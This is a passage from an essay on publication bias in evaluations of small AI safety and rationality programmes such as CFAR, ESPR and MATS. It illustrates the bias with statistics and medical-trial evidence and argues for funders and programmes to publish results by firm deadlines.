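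Some programmes are so small that they can only measure their effect by pooling several years of results. The summer programme in *On an RCT for ESPR* took 20 to 30 students a year. If it admitted half of its suitable applicants at random and put the rest on a waiting list, it would need between six and nine years of data to detect an effect of 0.3. A single year's result would be nearly useless. The organisers would never get an answer if they discarded the years that looked uninformative, and discarding mostly disappointing years would lead them to overestimate the effect.

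Publishing a disappointing result would also have done CFAR very little harm. A reader might have thought it equally likely that the workshops improved some outcome by 0.3 standard deviations or had no effect on it. If the trial had then found no difference at all between the groups, she should have lowered her estimate of the chance of an effect only from 50% to about 41%.

Silence can do more damage, because people draw conclusions from it. Suppose readers believe that organisations publish 90% of their encouraging results and 30% of their disappointing ones, and that the two kinds are equally common. Of every 100 studies, they would expect 5 encouraging ones and 35 disappointing ones to stay unpublished, so they could reasonably put the chance that an unpublished result was disappointing at 88%. For such a small trial, that should hardly change their view of the workshops, but they may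 well wonder what else the organisation has left out, as the member of the control group did.

### How the first results mislead

Suppose many programmes each run a trial with 50 people per group, and the true effect is always 0.1 standard deviations. Each estimate has a standard error of √(2/50) = 0.2, so it has to exceed 1.96 × 0.2 = 0.39 to be significant in the hoped-for direction. About 7% of the trials will manage this by luck. Their average estimate is:

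0.1 + 0.2 × φ(1.46) / {1 − Φ(1.46)} ≈ 0.48

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve, Φ is the share of the area under it to the left of a given point, and 1.46 is the number of standard errors between the true effect and the significance threshold. If the significant trials are published first, the average effect in the early literature is nearly five times the true effect, even though every trial was honestly run and correctly analysed.

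The error shrinks as the other trials appear. The table assumes that those that do appear are a random selection of the rest.

| Trials published so far | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Only those with a significant benefit | 0.48 |
| Those and a quarter of the rest | 0.17 |
| Those and half of the rest | 0.13 |
| All of them | 0.10 |

Most of the exaggeration disappears once a quarter of the other trials are out, so publishing even some null results is well worth the effort. Delay matters most when people make decisions early. A funder that doubles its spending in the first year relies on the figure of 0.48 and has spent the money before the correction arrives.

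Publication bias exaggerates larger effects less. If the true effect were 0.5, about 71% of the trials would find a significant benefit, and the average effect in those trials would be 0.60, only a fifth too high. The bias is therefore worst for programmes with small effects and small cohorts.

### What happened in medicine

*Effect of the Statistical Significance of Results on the Time to Completion and Publication of Randomized Efficacy Trials* (Ioannidis, 1998) followed 109 trials, mostly on HIV, run by two American research networks. Trials that favoured the new treatment took a median of 4.3 years from first enrolment to publication, and negative trials took 6.5 years. Journals caused only part of the difference, because researchers took a median of 1.0 year to submit a favourable trial after finishing it and 1.6 years to submit a negative one. The researchers' own delay is the part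 relevant to fellowships and workshops, since few of them submit their evaluations to journals.

Other results are never published. Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared journal articles with the records of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, which had the results of all 74 trials they studied. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and companies published 37 of them. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were not published, and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. The average effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's records. This exaggeration was much smaller than fivefold, as we would expect when the drugs have some effect and about half of the trials succeed. Turner and colleagues could calculate it only because someone outside the companies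 had a complete set of results.

American law now requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public registry within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that, of 4,209 trials due to report by September 2019, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. Compliance was not improving, and DeVito and colleagues blamed a lack of enforcement. Sponsors that ran many trials were much more likely to comply than those that ran few, perhaps because they employ people to handle the paperwork.

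Those figures are several years old, and compliance may have changed since. They are still a reason to doubt voluntary promises to publish, because most results were not published on time even under a legal deadline, when nobody enforced it. A small non-profit that says its results are coming soon has no such deadline, and often has nobody whose job is to write them up.

### Analyses that only funders have seen

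Some evaluations of AI safety programmes have not been published. According to Ryan Kidd, Coefficient Giving never released its investigations of MATS. He expects that it also investigated its other large grantees, and that this contributed to its confidence in them. If he is right, Coefficient Giving may hold the best evidence on the programmes it funds.

When a funder doesn't publish its analysis, outsiders have to infer the result from the grant. If Coefficient Giving renews a fellowship's funding, other donors may assume that its analysis was favourable. That may be true, but the grantmakers may instead have found the effect very uncertain and decided that the possible benefits justified the risk. A donor less willing to take risks would want to know which reason applied.

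ML4Good's impact assessment was also unpublished until the 2026 audit prompted its release. Because an outsider's criticism determined the timing, the release is weak evidence of whether ML4Good would have published a worse result. Other programmes probably have similar documents attached to old grant applications, and those whose figures look good have more reason to publish them.

Funders may also discourage better studies, because an organisation that expects to lose its grant over a null result has reason to avoid producing one. *On an RCT for ESPR* argues that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) might give the summer programme a perverse incentive if it preferred alumni profiles now to stronger evidence in two or three years. Designing a trial is hard, but the assessment regards the incentive not to ask the question at all as the bigger problem. It adds that funders shouldn't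 treat a programme's gradual improvement as an admission of failure.

### Should funders publish?

Thomas-Walters thinks that publishing Coefficient Giving's analyses would help programmes learn from each other. Another commenter on the audit wrote that publication would also let applicants judge whether a programme was worth their time, other donors use the findings, and outsiders improve the method. A third, who has tried to estimate the cost-effectiveness of AI safety grants, wished that Coefficient Giving would publish its rough calculations for grants above $10 million. He assumed that grantmakers had already done most of the work by making those calculations.

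Kidd initially argued that internal analyses might be better than independent ones, because Coefficient Giving employs most of the top grantmakers and evaluators in AI safety and judging this work requires detailed technical knowledge. Under pressure, he agreed that an independent analysis by a capable team would be preferable, but doubted that such a team would be easy to hire. This argument is about who should do the analysis and is not a reason to keep it private. One commenter observed that outsiders can't tell how good Coefficient Giving is at impact analysis, because they haven't seen any of its analyses. Another pointed out that grantmakers look for the best available grant, which is different from measuring what a programme caused. If the analysis were published, readers could tell which of the two Coefficient Giving had done.

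There are better arguments for secrecy. Grantmakers may write less frankly about a programme's weaknesses if its staff and rivals will read the result. A harsh assessment from the field's largest funder could force a small organisation to close, even if the assessment was wrong. Applicants who know exactly how a funder estimates impact can tailor their figures to match, which may be what one commenter meant by suggesting that openness about funding decisions could corrupt the process. Openness also attracts criticism, since critics have little to go on when a funder publishes nothing. GiveWell, which publishes its reasoning about the charities it supports, drew some criticism after one of its projects failed.

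These are good reasons not to publish every internal memo, but much weaker reasons to withhold the basic details: how many alumni the analysts traced, what comparison they used, and what effect they estimated, with its uncertainty. Before release, the funder could remove candid remarks about staff and let the programme correct factual errors. If a programme is very small, the funder could publish a combined result for several grantees. Coefficient Giving has already published a retrospective on one round of career grants, which said it was considering a project to set clearer standards for how grantees monitor outcomes. A good start would be to publish a summary of its own work on a grantee as large as MATS.

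### Promises that are easy to check

When a programme sends out its first survey, it should announce the date by which it will publish the results. If the last follow-up is due in October 2027, it might promise a report by the end of January 2028. A promise to publish "soon" is too vague, because nobody can say when the deadline has passed. CFAR used the word about the 2012 trial in both 2013 and 2015. MATS could set a date for the updated impact analysis that Kidd says it is working on. A programme that is going to miss its date can post a new one with a sentence of explanation.

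The promised report should be short enough that busy people will write it. For each group and each outcome, it should give the number of people, the average and the standard deviation, before and after the programme. It should also include the number of people who didn't answer and describe where the analysis departed from the plan. Staff can draw up the tables before the results arrive and then fill in the numbers. This takes perhaps a day, and the report would contain enough for somebody else to pool the trial with others. A longer discussion can follow when there is time.

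Programmes also need a public list of the studies they have started, including any they have abandoned. CFAR set a good example in its December 2015 list by mentioning that it had never followed up the participants of one 2013 workshop. Such a list is most useful if it is posted before anybody complains. Until the full report is out, staff should avoid quoting individual outcomes, good or bad, in fundraising appeals.

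Somebody other than the programme should be able to act if it misses its publication deadline. An outside analyst could hold a copy of the data and have written permission to publish the summary tables three months after the deadline. A funder could hold back the last tenth of an evaluation grant until the report is public. It could also require every applicant to publish a version of any impact assessment submitted with its application. If only successful applicants had to publish, the weakest results would again go unpublished.

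The people who took part should get the report too. Members of CFAR's control group filled in long surveys two years in a row and asked their friends to help, without getting a workshop in return. If CFAR has kept their answers, it could still publish a table of group averages.
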